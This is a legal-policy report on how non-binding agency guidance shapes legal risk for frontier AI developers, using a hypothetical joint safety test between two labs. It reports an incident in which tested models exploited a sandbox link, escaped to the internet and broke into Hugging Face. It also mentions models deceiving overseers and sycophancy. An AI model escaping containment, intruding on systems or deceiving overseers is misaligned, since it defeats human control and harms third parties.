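# Non-binding regulatory guidance and its effect on legal risk for frontier AI developers

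## Legal risk, its sources, and the place of guidance

Regulatory guidance is an official statement of how a government agency interprets a law or intends to enforce it. It comes as letters, policy statements, manuals and answers to questions. Agencies issue it without the procedure that would give a rule the force of law, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. Companies still follow it closely because it affects their legal risk, meaning how likely someone is to bring a case against them and what the case could cost.

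Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have more reason than most to want regulatory guidance. Legislators had other industries in mind when they wrote much of the law that governs these companies' work, and nobody can be sure how a court will apply a hacking statute to a software agent, or an antitrust statute to a meeting about safety.

On December 3, 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence". *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (STL.News, 2026) explains that an executive order of September 29 made this the executive branch's official term for ordinary artificial intelligence. Under the guidance, prosecutors should ask whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what people instructed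 the system to do and what it then did. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the memorandum creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular record-keeping procedure. But a company lawyer who reads it learns what a prosecutor will want to see after an accident, and will probably change the company's record-keeping.

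### Old laws and new conduct

Some statutes address frontier developers specifically. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires them to disclose their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) treats the Act, together with similar laws in California and Illinois, as a de facto national standard for such reporting. General law covers the rest of what developers do.

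In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards, in an environment with a single link to the outside. The models found a flaw in that link, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Hugging Face described about 17,000 actions taken with little or no human direction, according to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026). On September 29, a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California sued on November 16 under its unfair-competition statute and the doctrine of public nuisance, which covers conduct harmful to a whole community. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to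 losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Six bodies of existing law matter most for frontier developers.

- **The Sherman Act** is the main US antitrust statute. It prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between rival laboratories to slow development can look like one, since lawyers can describe it as an agreement to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* makes that point at length.
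- **Section 5 of the FTC Act** prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, along with unfair methods of competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and a company that advertises a model as safe when its own tests suggest otherwise is an obvious target.
- **The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act** is the federal hacking statute. It makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorisation and obtain information from it, and a further provision covers damage that an intruder causes recklessly.
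- **Securities fraud rules** forbid materially false or misleading statements to investors. They reach private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones.
- **Product liability** is mostly state law. It makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products, in some cases without proof that anyone was careless.
- **Export controls** require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export too.

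The reach of these laws is disputed. *AI Gone Rogue* suggests that a company could be exposed to liability under the hacking statute's recklessness provision if it deliberately disabled a model's guardrails while leaving the model connected to an outside network. But the provision requires intentional access, and with an autonomous agent it is hard to say whose intention that would be. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that some experts and policymakers want AI companies to face consequences for such intrusions, but that existing law provides no clear-cut answer. Since January 1, 2026, defendants in California civil cases cannot argue that their AI "autonomously caused the harm".

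Ordinary negligence law also applies, and it does not let an industry set its own standard of care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that sailed without a working radio receiver. The owner was liable even though most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer could be liable even if its testing is no worse than its rivals'.

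### Who can bring a case

Five kinds of party can act on these laws, and they answer to different people.

**Federal prosecutors** can ask a court to imprison individuals and fine companies. The Sherman Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act carry criminal penalties, as do wilful breaches of securities and export law. Prosecutors also decide whether to charge a company or settle on terms, and the December memorandum bears on that choice. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the Justice Department disclaimed any role as a "general regulator" of AI but promised to prosecute misconduct. The department also has civil powers, and its Antitrust Division can sue to block an agreement without bringing criminal charges. Kambli, Nieves and Torchinsky, in *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators*, note that the department also runs a task force to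 challenge state AI laws, so it may be a developer's opponent in one case and its ally in another.

Federal civil agencies such as the FTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department's export-control office can seek injunctions, binding orders, civil penalties and, in some cases, the surrender of profits, but they cannot imprison anyone. For a first breach of section 5, the FTC can usually obtain an order but not a fine. It can seek fines if the company later violates that order or breaks a specific FTC rule. The order may also subject the company to outside audits for years. Kambli and colleagues advise developers to expect regulators to compare their public statements with their engineers' findings and internal test results.

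**State attorneys general** have been the most active of the five against OpenAI. Each enforces their own state's consumer-protection law and doesn't need federal approval. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, seeking injunctions, damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). State AG Report's *Florida AG sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims* also mentions a continuing state criminal investigation that involves chat logs linked to a university shooting. On October 14, eight more attorneys general sued the company, each in their own state's courts, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*.

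The sums in these cases depend heavily on how a court counts violations. In its suit over the Hugging Face intrusion, California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it can prove, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court treated a misleading safety claim as a separate violation for each of a million users, the total at that rate would be $2.5 billion.

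**Private plaintiffs** mainly seek damages but can also ask for injunctions. Antitrust law gives them a strong incentive to sue because successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses. Victims of an intrusion can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Private suits can arrive quickly. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down for the sake of safety, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that six days later four paying subscribers filed a proposed nationwide class action, arguing that the exchange was an illegal pact that would leave them with worse products. Even if the claim fails, the companies have to pay lawyers to answer it.

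**Foreign authorities** can fine a developer, order it to change a product or keep the product off their market. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (Kierans and colleagues discuss this threshold). Competition authorities in Brussels and London can penalise an agreement made in California between two American companies if it affects European or British markets. Testing can unintentionally cross borders. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026.

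### From statute to guidance

Among sources of law, guidance has the least force and statutes have the most, apart from the Constitution. Congress passes statutes, courts must apply them, and an agency cannot waive anyone else's right to sue under them.

Below that is the legislative rule, a regulation that an agency makes with power Congress has delegated to it. A valid legislative rule binds both the public and the agency, much as a statute does. To make one, the agency must follow the procedure in section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act. It publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, giving its legal authority and the substance of the proposal, and invites written comments from interested people. After considering the comments, it issues the final rule with a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose, and it normally waits at least 30 days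 before the rule takes effect. The process can take years for a contested rule.

Guidance is exempt from these steps under the same section. According to the text in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, the notice requirement does not apply to "interpretative rules" or "general statements of policy" unless another statute requires notice or a hearing. The 30-day wait does not apply to them either. An interpretive rule gives the agency's view of what a statute or regulation already means. A policy statement announces how the agency will use its discretion, which for an enforcement agency is largely the freedom to decide which cases to bring. If the FTC announced that a false claim about safety testing is a deceptive practice under section 5, that would be an interpretive rule. An announcement that it would not normally pursue companies that correct such claims within a week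 would be a policy statement.

The line between these statements and legislative rules is not always clear. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, observed in a 1976 recommendation (ACUS) that the statements are sometimes barely distinguishable from rules that require notice and comment, and that courts had occasionally required comment on them too. Decades later, Levin suggests in *Rulemaking and the guidance exemption* that disputes over the exception may be the most frequently litigated issue of rulemaking procedure in the federal courts. Agencies can also request comment voluntarily.

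The exception lets an agency act faster and change its mind more freely, but the resulting guidance lacks legal force. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts considered this tradeoff when the Chamber asked them whether safety cooperation between AI companies needs special protection. Most resisted a formal exemption from Congress but saw value in agency guidance. One preferred guidance because technology could make a statute obsolete, and agencies can more easily amend or withdraw outdated guidance.

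That argument is sound for policymakers, but the ease of withdrawal makes guidance hard for developers to rely on. Guidance also offers narrower protection. A statutory exemption can shield a company from every kind of plaintiff, whereas a Justice Department statement mainly concerns what the department itself will do. The subscribers who sued in September would still be free to pursue their case. Courts have developed separate bodies of doctrine on how far guidance binds the agency that issued it and how much weight a judge will give it.

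### Two developers and a joint test

To illustrate these risks, suppose that two rival frontier developers, A and B, each have an unreleased model. Each knows its own tests have blind spots, so they agree to test each other's models for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving overseers, breaking out of a test environment or helping a user build a weapon. Each gives the other's safety team access to its model through a private connection, with some safety filters off, but keeps the model's underlying files to itself. They share the results with each other before either model goes on sale.

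In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal tests on each other's models, relaxing some external safety filters, and exchanged results before publishing them (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Every model except OpenAI's o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI (2025) called the collaboration the first of its kind. But the models were all public by then, so neither company learned much about what its rival was about to launch.

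Developers let outside testers, but not competitors, examine unreleased models. A government tester, unlike a competitor, has no product of its own to adjust based on what it sees. By May 2026, all five major US laboratories had agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

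A and B do, so the Sherman Act is their most obvious worry. Test results on an unreleased model can reveal how capable it is and roughly when it will ship. If the results are alarming, the two teams may discuss whether both companies should delay release, and that conversation would begin to resemble the one the subscribers sued over.

The other laws create less obvious risks. B has consented to A's access, so the testing itself should raise little difficulty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but B's consent does not help if the model escapes and enters someone else's computers. Once B holds a report that its model deceives its overseers, any reassuring public statement about the model's safety becomes riskier under section 5, state consumer law and, if investors relied on it, securities law. An injured user's lawyer would want the same report as evidence that B knew of the defect.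 A's team may include foreign citizens, which raises the question of export controls, and both companies presumably plan to sell in Europe, so EU law may also apply.

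## The instruments and how they are issued

Two AI developers that plan to give each other access to their models could first ask a government agency how it would treat the plan. Several US agencies answer such questions in writing, but the answers differ in how far they bind the agency. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division will tell a company whether it currently intends to sue, but it can change its position later. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services issues opinions that, by statute, bind the whole department. Agencies also publish guidance without being asked, and companies must then judge for themselves whether it covers them.

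### Asking for a business review letter

A and B worry most about the Sherman Act, so they would probably start with the Antitrust Division's business review letter. The Division issues these letters under 28 CFR 50.6, a regulation the Justice Department adopted in 1968 and last amended in 1977. According to the department's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*, the practice began with the "railroad release", a decision to forgo criminal antitrust proceedings, and later expanded to cover mergers. The department acknowledges in the regulation's opening sentence that it has no authority to give advisory opinions to private parties. The Division therefore uses the letter to state how it intends to respond to a plan, without ruling on whether the plan is lawful.

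The company writes to the Assistant Attorney General who heads the Division. According to the Justice Department's guide to the procedure, the Division considers only proposed conduct, and its usual reason for refusing a request outright is that the conduct has already begun. A and B would therefore have to ask before their first test. Both would have to join the request, since a letter covers only those who requested it. A third developer that wanted to join the arrangement a year later would need its own letter.

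The request must come with "all relevant data", including background information, complete copies of the operative documents and detailed statements of any oral side agreements. For A and B, that would mean the access contract, the test plan and anything their safety teams had agreed over the phone about how to respond to bad results. Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* adds that the Division expects details of the affected markets and their important participants. The Division can ask for more documents, and its lawyers make their own inquiries.

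A company may withdraw its request at any time, but the Division can keep the documents and use them for "all governmental purposes". While a request is pending, the Division can still sue, and the company must still notify the government of any merger the law requires it to report.

After its review the Division usually gives one of three replies. It may state that it has no present intention to challenge the conduct, announce that it will sue if the company goes ahead, or decline to state its intentions, in which case it might or might not sue later. Only a written letter signed by the Assistant Attorney General or a delegate counts. In 2026 Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, the Division's current head, said that anyone at a frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, but under the regulation no official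 can clear a plan in a meeting.

In January 2021, fifteen universities, including Harvard and Columbia, received a favourable letter about their plan to license some of their patents jointly through a new company. Murray (2021), in *University Technology Licensing Program Business Review Request*, told them that the Division had "no present intention to challenge the program". Murray retells the plan over several pages, carefully attributing the facts to the universities, and then weighs its benefits against its harms. A single physical-science patent is hard to license because a useful product may need hundreds of them, so a joint catalogue could bring inventions to market that would otherwise sit unused. But a pool that combines competing patents can raise prices, and these universities, unlike the members of earlier pools, would generally give up the right to license the same patents separately.

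Murray relied heavily on safeguards that the universities had already written into their contracts. The universities would screen out competing patents, for instance, and an independent expert would decide whether a patent that got past the screening competed with another. The letter covered only the three technical fields in the request, so the universities would have to ask again if they wanted the same comfort for a fourth. Likewise, a letter to A and B about tests for deception would give them little comfort if they moved on to comparing release dates.

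Even a favourable letter states the Division's intention only as of the day of signing. The Division remains "completely free" to bring any case that it later thinks the public interest requires. According to the regulation, the Division has never brought a criminal case after stating that it had no present intention to act, so long as the company had made full and true disclosure. White & Case's *COVID-19 Competitor Collaborations* calls this de facto immunity from criminal prosecution. That is a fair description of the record, but the department does not promise to continue this restraint, and the regulation's statement does not extend to civil suits.

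When the Division replies, it issues a press release and opens a public file containing the request and its letter. It adds the supporting information within 30 days, and the file stays open for a year. A company that wants to keep a document out must identify it precisely, state the shortest period of secrecy it needs and show good cause, for example that disclosure would harm its dealings with customers or competitors. The Division generally withholds confidential commercial information, so A and B could expect to protect their test methods. They could not count on concealing that they had made a request, because the Division may name them in a press release even if it withholds other information.

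### Thirty years of letters and a relaunch

The Division issued more than 150 business review letters between 1991 and 2021, according to Morrison Foerster. Most must date from before 2005, because Lathrop GPM's *Antitrust Division's Expedited Review of Business Conduct Related to COVID-19* reports that the Division has usually issued only one or two a year since then. It received fewer than five requests a year from 2009 to 2019. The requesters were varied. The Justice Department's *Business Review Letters* lists a media-ratings council and a cancer charity run by chief executives among the recipients in 2008, and in 2013 the Division cleared a joint venture that would become the only provider of flight support at a Connecticut airport.

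Lathrop GPM suspects that the wait for a reply discouraged companies. Morrison Foerster gives the normal response time as three to six months, but Lathrop GPM found that replies since 2015 took from nearly three months to almost a year. The universities waited five and a half months.

The Division worked faster during the COVID-19 pandemic. On March 24, 2020, the Division and the FTC promised to answer requests about pandemic health and safety within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. The first letter, issued eleven days after that announcement, allowed five medical suppliers to cooperate on finding and distributing masks, gowns and gloves. In July the Division cleared an exchange of limited information about factories among six drug companies that hoped to make antibody treatments. The Justice Department's *Spotlight on Response to COVID-19* counts six expedited letters,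 and the Division issued nine letters of all kinds that year.

These early pandemic plans were easier to answer quickly. Lathrop GPM notes that government agencies were involved in the first three, and that the companies promised to stop when the emergency ended and limited the exchange of sensitive business information. The seven-day period also began only once the file was complete, and compiling the file can take a company longer than the review. Still, the difference between seven days and several months suggests that much of the ordinary delay comes from how the Division prioritizes these requests.

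Politics may also have contributed to the rush. Three of the first seven letters of 2020 were unrelated to the pandemic. Wolters Kluwer's *Seven U.S. business review letters in seven months* (2020) speculated that some companies wanted approval from a business-friendly administration while it was still in office.

The programme was then inactive from the start of the Biden administration in 2021 until July 8, 2026. In a speech on intellectual property that day at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Deputy Assistant Attorney General Dina Kallay gave companies an "open invitation" to submit requests again, according to Morrison Foerster. The prepared text, *The Innovation Dance*, does not mention the letters, so she presumably added the invitation when she spoke.

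Morrison Foerster thinks the revival matters more now because the agencies have withdrawn much of their general guidance on cooperation between competitors. But the firm warns that the Division is short of staff and may take longer than it used to. Four weeks after the invitation, the Division withdrew a letter it had sent to Institutional Shareholder Services in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*).

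### No-action letters

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs a similar process through its staff. A company's lawyers write to the relevant division, describe a planned transaction and explain why they think it complies with securities law. Under procedures the SEC published in 1980, they must name the companies involved and keep to the actual facts, because the staff will not answer hypothetical questions. If the staff are satisfied, an official replies that the division would not recommend enforcement action to the Commission over the transaction as described.

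The wording of a staff letter does not bind the commissioners, who decide whether to sue. But they depend on the staff to bring them cases, so in practice a letter gives more protection than its wording suggests. The staff can change their position later, and courts do not treat the letters as law.

The SEC publishes both the request and the reply, though the staff can agree to delay publication for up to 120 days. Lawyers for other companies then read the letters as a guide to what the staff will tolerate, so a letter to one company about one set of facts can shape a whole industry's practice.

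No rule requires SEC staff to reply to requests for their views. For many years, companies that wanted to leave a shareholder's proposal off the ballot at their annual meeting sent hundreds of these requests each season. In November 2025 the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance announced that it would stop giving its views on most of them for the coming season. Companies had to decide for themselves whether the rules allowed them to exclude a proposal, and defend the decision if the shareholder sued.

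In 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted the no-action letter for new financial products. It sent the first one in September 2017 to Upstart, an online lender whose model considered applicants' education and work history as well as their credit records. Bureau staff wrote that they had no present intention to recommend action against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending. In return, Upstart agreed to report regularly on its lending and compliance.

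This gave the bureau evidence it could not easily have collected otherwise about how an unfamiliar lending model behaved in practice. In 2019 the bureau published Upstart's comparison of its own model with a traditional one. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants, at average interest rates 16 percent lower. The numbers came from the company that benefited from the letter, so they are weaker evidence than an independent audit would have been.

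In 2020 the bureau replaced the letter with a three-year version issued in its own name, which is a stronger commitment than a staff recommendation. Upstart then wanted to add variables to its model, and the bureau said it would need time to review the changes. In 2022 Upstart asked the bureau to end the letter early so that it could make the changes without waiting. A letter that describes one version of a model becomes a burden when the company wants to update the model. Frontier developers would run into this problem sooner because they update their models several times a year.

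### Advisory opinions from the FTC

The FTC's procedure for advisory opinions is in sections 1.1 to 1.4 of its rules of practice. Anyone may ask about a course of action they propose to take. The five-member Commission answers only when the question is substantial or novel and no clear precedent exists, or when its advice would be of significant public interest. Otherwise its staff may answer, and staff have written most of the published opinions.

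The applicant states the question, cites the law that raises it and sets out all the facts it believes to be material. The FTC may ignore letters about unnamed companies. It will ordinarily refuse to answer a question if it or another agency is already investigating the same conduct, or if an informed answer would require extensive investigation or testing. That last ground could be a serious obstacle for a frontier developer. For example, if a developer asked whether it could advertise a model as safe for unsupervised use by children, the FTC could hardly answer without testing the model and would probably decline.

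Advice from the FTC gives an applicant more protection if it comes from the Commission itself than if it comes from staff. The Commission can withdraw its own advice, but it must notify the applicant, and it promises not to proceed against the applicant for anything done in good faith under the advice. To qualify, the applicant must have presented all the relevant facts fully and accurately, and must stop promptly when notified of the withdrawal. The promise does not cover staff advice, which the Commission can withdraw and, where appropriate, follow with a case. The Antitrust Division makes no similar promise in its regulation.

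The FTC puts the request and the advice, including names and details, on its public record as soon as the applicant has received the advice. An applicant that wants particular information kept confidential has to ask separately. The rules set no deadline for a reply.

### Guidance that nobody has to ask for

A policy statement avoids most of these burdens, because any company can read it without filing anything. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC explained in a joint policy statement that properly designed exchanges of technical cyber threat data between companies, such as the signatures of known attacks, were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* contrasts such data with information about prices, output, customers or strategic plans, which the agencies treat as sensitive.

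The drawback is that no official has looked at the company's own plan. A company that shares threat data under the 2014 statement must decide for itself whether its exchange is "properly designed", and it learns whether the agencies agree only if they investigate.

Some policy statements do lead to an individual answer, but about past conduct. In February 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced terms for companies that report their own financial fraud. Such a company can receive a conditional declination, a decision not to prosecute if it meets certain conditions, within weeks of coming forward (Griswold, *Corporate Voluntary Self-Disclosure for the Southern District of New York*). The Justice Department followed in March with a policy for the whole department. The business review procedure covers only future conduct, so a company could not use it for a past violation.

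Safety zones are a more precise kind of policy statement. The agencies describe conduct in measurable terms and announce that they will not challenge it "absent extraordinary circumstances". The National Law Review notes that the limits were usually narrow and conservative, and that the agencies did not presume conduct outside them to be unlawful.

The best-known safety zone appeared in the 2000 FTC and Justice Department antitrust guidelines on collaborations among competitors. It applied when the collaboration and its participants together held no more than 20 percent of each market that the collaboration might affect. A joint purchasing scheme between two companies with 8 and 9 percent of a market would fall within the zone, because their combined share is 17 percent. If each company had 12 percent, the scheme would fall outside it, and the agencies would assess its effects in the ordinary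 way. Agreements to fix prices or divide up customers could not qualify at any market share, because they are illegal under antitrust law regardless of their effects.

The guidelines had a separate zone for research, where market shares may not exist yet. The agencies would not normally object to a joint research project over its effects on innovation if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Each of those efforts also needed the specialised assets and the incentive to do similar research. The test suited industries in which a handful of well-funded laboratories pursue the same goal, but someone still had to judge which rivals were close enough substitutes.

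A company can apply limits like these without telling the government, which makes a safety zone cheaper than a letter and available immediately. A safety zone works badly when the market definition is disputed. A and B together have a tiny share if the relevant market is all software, but they may hold half of it if the market is the most capable general-purpose models.

In December 2024 the FTC voted 3 to 2 along party lines to withdraw the 2000 guidelines, and the agencies told companies to consult statutes and case law instead, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Back to the Antitrust Basics*. In February 2026 the Justice Department (2026) and the FTC asked for public comment on possible new guidance, and some in the AI industry want it to include a safety zone for safety work.

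### Opinions with the force of law

Congress has sometimes specified by statute the legal effect of an agency's answer. In two of the resulting procedures, a company describes a plan and an agency replies in writing, as in the procedures above, but the reply has legal effect.

The first comes from health care. The federal anti-kickback statute makes it a crime to pay for the referral of patients whose care the government funds. The offence is broad enough that it can cover ordinary discounts and partnerships. In 1996 Congress ordered the Department of Health and Human Services to issue advisory opinions on the statute, in consultation with the Attorney General. The department's inspector general issues them. A hospital or drug company describes an arrangement that already exists or that it genuinely plans to enter, certifies that the description is true and complete, and pays the cost of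 the review. Once the inspector general formally accepts the request, it has 60 days to issue the opinion, not counting time spent waiting for further information.

The opinion binds both the department and the requester. If the inspector general has approved an arrangement, the department cannot punish the requester for carrying it out as described. The department can rescind the opinion later, but it will not sanction the requester for past conduct if the requester relied on the opinion in good faith and stops promptly. Congress also barred anyone from using a company's failure to seek an opinion as evidence that the company intended to break the law. The inspector general publishes the opinions with the requesters' names removed, but only the requester may rely on an opinion.

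The health department is the only federal agency the opinions bind, so the Justice Department, which prosecutes kickback crimes, is formally free to take a different view.

The Justice Department itself gives opinions on foreign bribery. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids companies to bribe foreign officials and requires the Attorney General to answer their questions about planned conduct within 30 days of a complete request. The request must concern a real transaction, and the part in question must not have happened yet. A senior officer with responsibility for the deal signs the request. If the department decides that the conduct conforms to its "present enforcement policy", the conduct is presumed lawful in any later enforcement action under the Act's bribery provisions. The government can rebut the presumption by showing that a violation is more likely than not.

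The wording is close to that of a business review letter, in which the same department states its "present enforcement intention". Unlike a business review letter, the bribery opinion creates a presumption that courts must apply, because Congress wrote it into the Act. The bribery procedure also gives requesters more confidentiality, since the statute exempts their documents from public-records requests and the department usually publishes a summary without naming the company.

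Companies have made little use of the opinion procedure. The department published no bribery opinions between late 2014 and August 2020. Even with a legal presumption and a 30-day deadline, companies were apparently reluctant to describe a doubtful deal to the people who might prosecute it.

No comparable statute lets a developer obtain a binding advance opinion on safety cooperation under the Sherman Act or on safety claims under section 5. For those questions, A and B would have to rely on a business review letter, an FTC advisory opinion or a general policy statement. The table below compares these three with the other instruments.

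| Instrument | Issuer | Who may rely on it | Legal effect | Time taken | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Antitrust Division, Justice Department | Companies that joined the request | States the Division's present intention; does not bind courts or private plaintiffs | Usually three to six months, sometimes nearly a year | Press release and public file; the Division may withhold some documents |
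| SEC staff no-action letter | Staff of an SEC division | The requester; others use it as a guide | States what the staff would recommend; does not bind the commissioners or courts | No deadline | Public, with a delay of up to 120 days on request |
| FTC advisory opinion | The Commission or its staff | The requester | The Commission will not act over good-faith reliance on its own advice; staff advice carries no such promise | No deadline | Public once the requester has the advice |
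| Consumer finance no-action letter (Upstart) | Bureau staff in 2017, the bureau itself in 2020 | Upstart | Covers the bureau's own enforcement; does not bind borrowers or other agencies | Target of 60 days from a complete application under the bureau's 2019 policy | Public |
| Policy statement | Any agency | Anyone whose conduct fits | States how the agency plans to use its discretion | Available at once | Public |
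| Safety zone (2000 guidelines, now withdrawn) | Justice Department and FTC | Any collaboration within the limits | The agencies would not sue "absent extraordinary circumstances"; did not bind private plaintiffs | Available at once | Public |
| Health department advisory opinion | Inspector general, Department of Health and Human Services | The requester | Binds the department and the requester | 60 days from formal acceptance, with pauses | Public, without the requester's name |
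| Foreign-bribery opinion | Justice Department | The requester | Courts presume the conduct lawful unless the government proves otherwise | 30 days from a complete request | Public summary, usually without names |

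## How guidance lowers legal risk, and how it can raise it

Suppose A and B apply for a business review letter on their joint test, and the Antitrust Division replies that it has no present intention to sue. They can estimate the letter's value by comparing what lawsuits might cost them with and without it.

The calculation starts with a list of everyone who might bring a case. For each of them, A and B multiply the chance of a case by the loss if it comes, then add up the results:

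expected legal cost = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

Here p is the chance that a particular enforcer brings a case, and L is the average loss if it does. In Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), a drug company executive describes nearly the same calculation, multiplying the "probability" of enforcement by the "damage" to the business.

The expected loss includes legal fees and staff time, which a company pays for even if it wins, plus any penalty multiplied by the chance of losing. For example, a private antitrust suit might cost $30 million to defend and carry a 30 percent chance of a $900 million award, three times the plaintiffs' own losses. The expected loss is then $30 million plus $270 million, or $300 million.

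An accusation can also damage a company's reputation. Parrillo reviews studies of how share prices react to news of enforcement. When the alleged victims are outsiders, as in most pollution cases, the company loses roughly as much market value as it later pays in penalties and damages. When the alleged victims are customers or investors, the loss is often much larger. In accounting fraud cases, it was about seven times the payments. A developer accused of misleading its users about safety would probably lose much more market value than it paid in penalties and damages.

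### The joint test in numbers

The table applies the formula to A and B's joint test, using invented figures and assuming the test is worth $30 million to the two companies together. It leaves out the FTC and foreign authorities to keep the calculation short.

| | Loss if a case comes | No letter | Favourable letter | Favourable letter, with publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $400m | 5% → $20m | 0.5% → $2m | 0.5% → $2m |
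| State attorneys general | $200m | 2% → $4m | 1.5% → $3m | 1.5% → $3m |
| Private plaintiffs | $300m | 4% → $12m | 3% → $9m | 8% → $24m |
| Expected legal cost | | $36m | $14m | $29m |
| Cost of applying | | none | $1m | $1m |
| **Net value of the test** | | **–$6m** | **+$15m** | **$0** |

Without a letter, A and B should drop the test because they expect to lose $6 million on it. With a favourable letter, they expect to gain $15 million from the same test.

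The letter cuts the expected legal cost by $22 million, and $18 million of that comes from the Justice Department line. The other two lines fall only a little, because the letter does not bar states or private plaintiffs from suing. It might still discourage some of them, since a published explanation of why a plan is harmless makes a suit against it less attractive. They also sometimes follow a federal case with their own, and the letter makes a federal case less likely.

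Once A and B have the letter, $12 million of their remaining $14 million in expected cost comes from the states and private plaintiffs, who promised them nothing. If they ignored even a perfect promise from the Justice Department, the expected cost would be $16 million, so a test worth $15 million would still not be worth running.

Guidance is most valuable when it comes from the agency most likely to sue. An FTC opinion on safety advertising might be less useful to a developer than a Justice Department letter on joint testing, because state attorneys general can bring much the same case over the advertising and have recently been quicker than the FTC to do so.

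### Why uncertainty deters lawful conduct

The 5 percent in the first column is the chance that a case is brought, and A and B may be quite sure they would win it. Companies can abandon lawful projects because they cannot tell what a court will allow.

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out when this happens, and published an article on the same subject the next year, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Their model has a single variable, x, for how far a company pushes some activity that benefits it and may harm others. For A and B, x could be the amount of information they share. B(x) is the benefit to the company and L(x) is the expected harm to everyone else. The company does not know where a court will set the legal limit, so F(x) stands for the chance that the limit turns out to be below x. A company over the limit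 pays for all the harm, and a company under it pays nothing. On average the company keeps:

B(x) – F(x)L(x)

There is some level, x₀, at which a further step would bring the company exactly as much benefit as it would cause harm to others. Society would want the company to stop there. The company's own gain from going one small step beyond x₀ is:

[1 – F(x₀)]L′(x₀) – F′(x₀)L(x₀)

L′ is the extra harm from that step, and F′ is the extra chance of liability. The first term is the part of the extra harm that the company expects never to pay for, which leads it to go too far. The second term is the added chance of having to pay for all the harm at once, and it makes the company stop short. If the second term is larger, the company gives up activity that would have done more good than harm.

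In a simpler version, A and B have only two choices. They could exchange full test transcripts, worth $30 million to them, or short summaries, worth $20 million. They put the chance of losing in court at 5 percent for transcripts and 1 percent for summaries, and losing would cost $400 million either way. After subtracting the expected loss, transcripts are worth $10 million ($30 million minus $20 million) and summaries are worth $16 million ($20 million minus $4 million). They choose the summaries, even though by their own estimate there is a 95 percent chance that transcripts are lawful.

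Calfee and Craswell show that a court's mistakes need not cancel out, even if it is as likely to be too lenient as too strict. In their example of such a court, companies are usually too cautious, but they tend to be too careless when the best conduct leaves almost no risk of harm. The same vague law could therefore make a developer too timid about sharing test results with a rival and too relaxed about keeping its models inside a test environment.

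Higher penalties do not necessarily help. When ordinary damages already make companies too cautious, the ideal award in Calfee and Craswell's model is smaller than the harm, but antitrust law awards three times the harm. They also find that risk-averse companies will be even more cautious.

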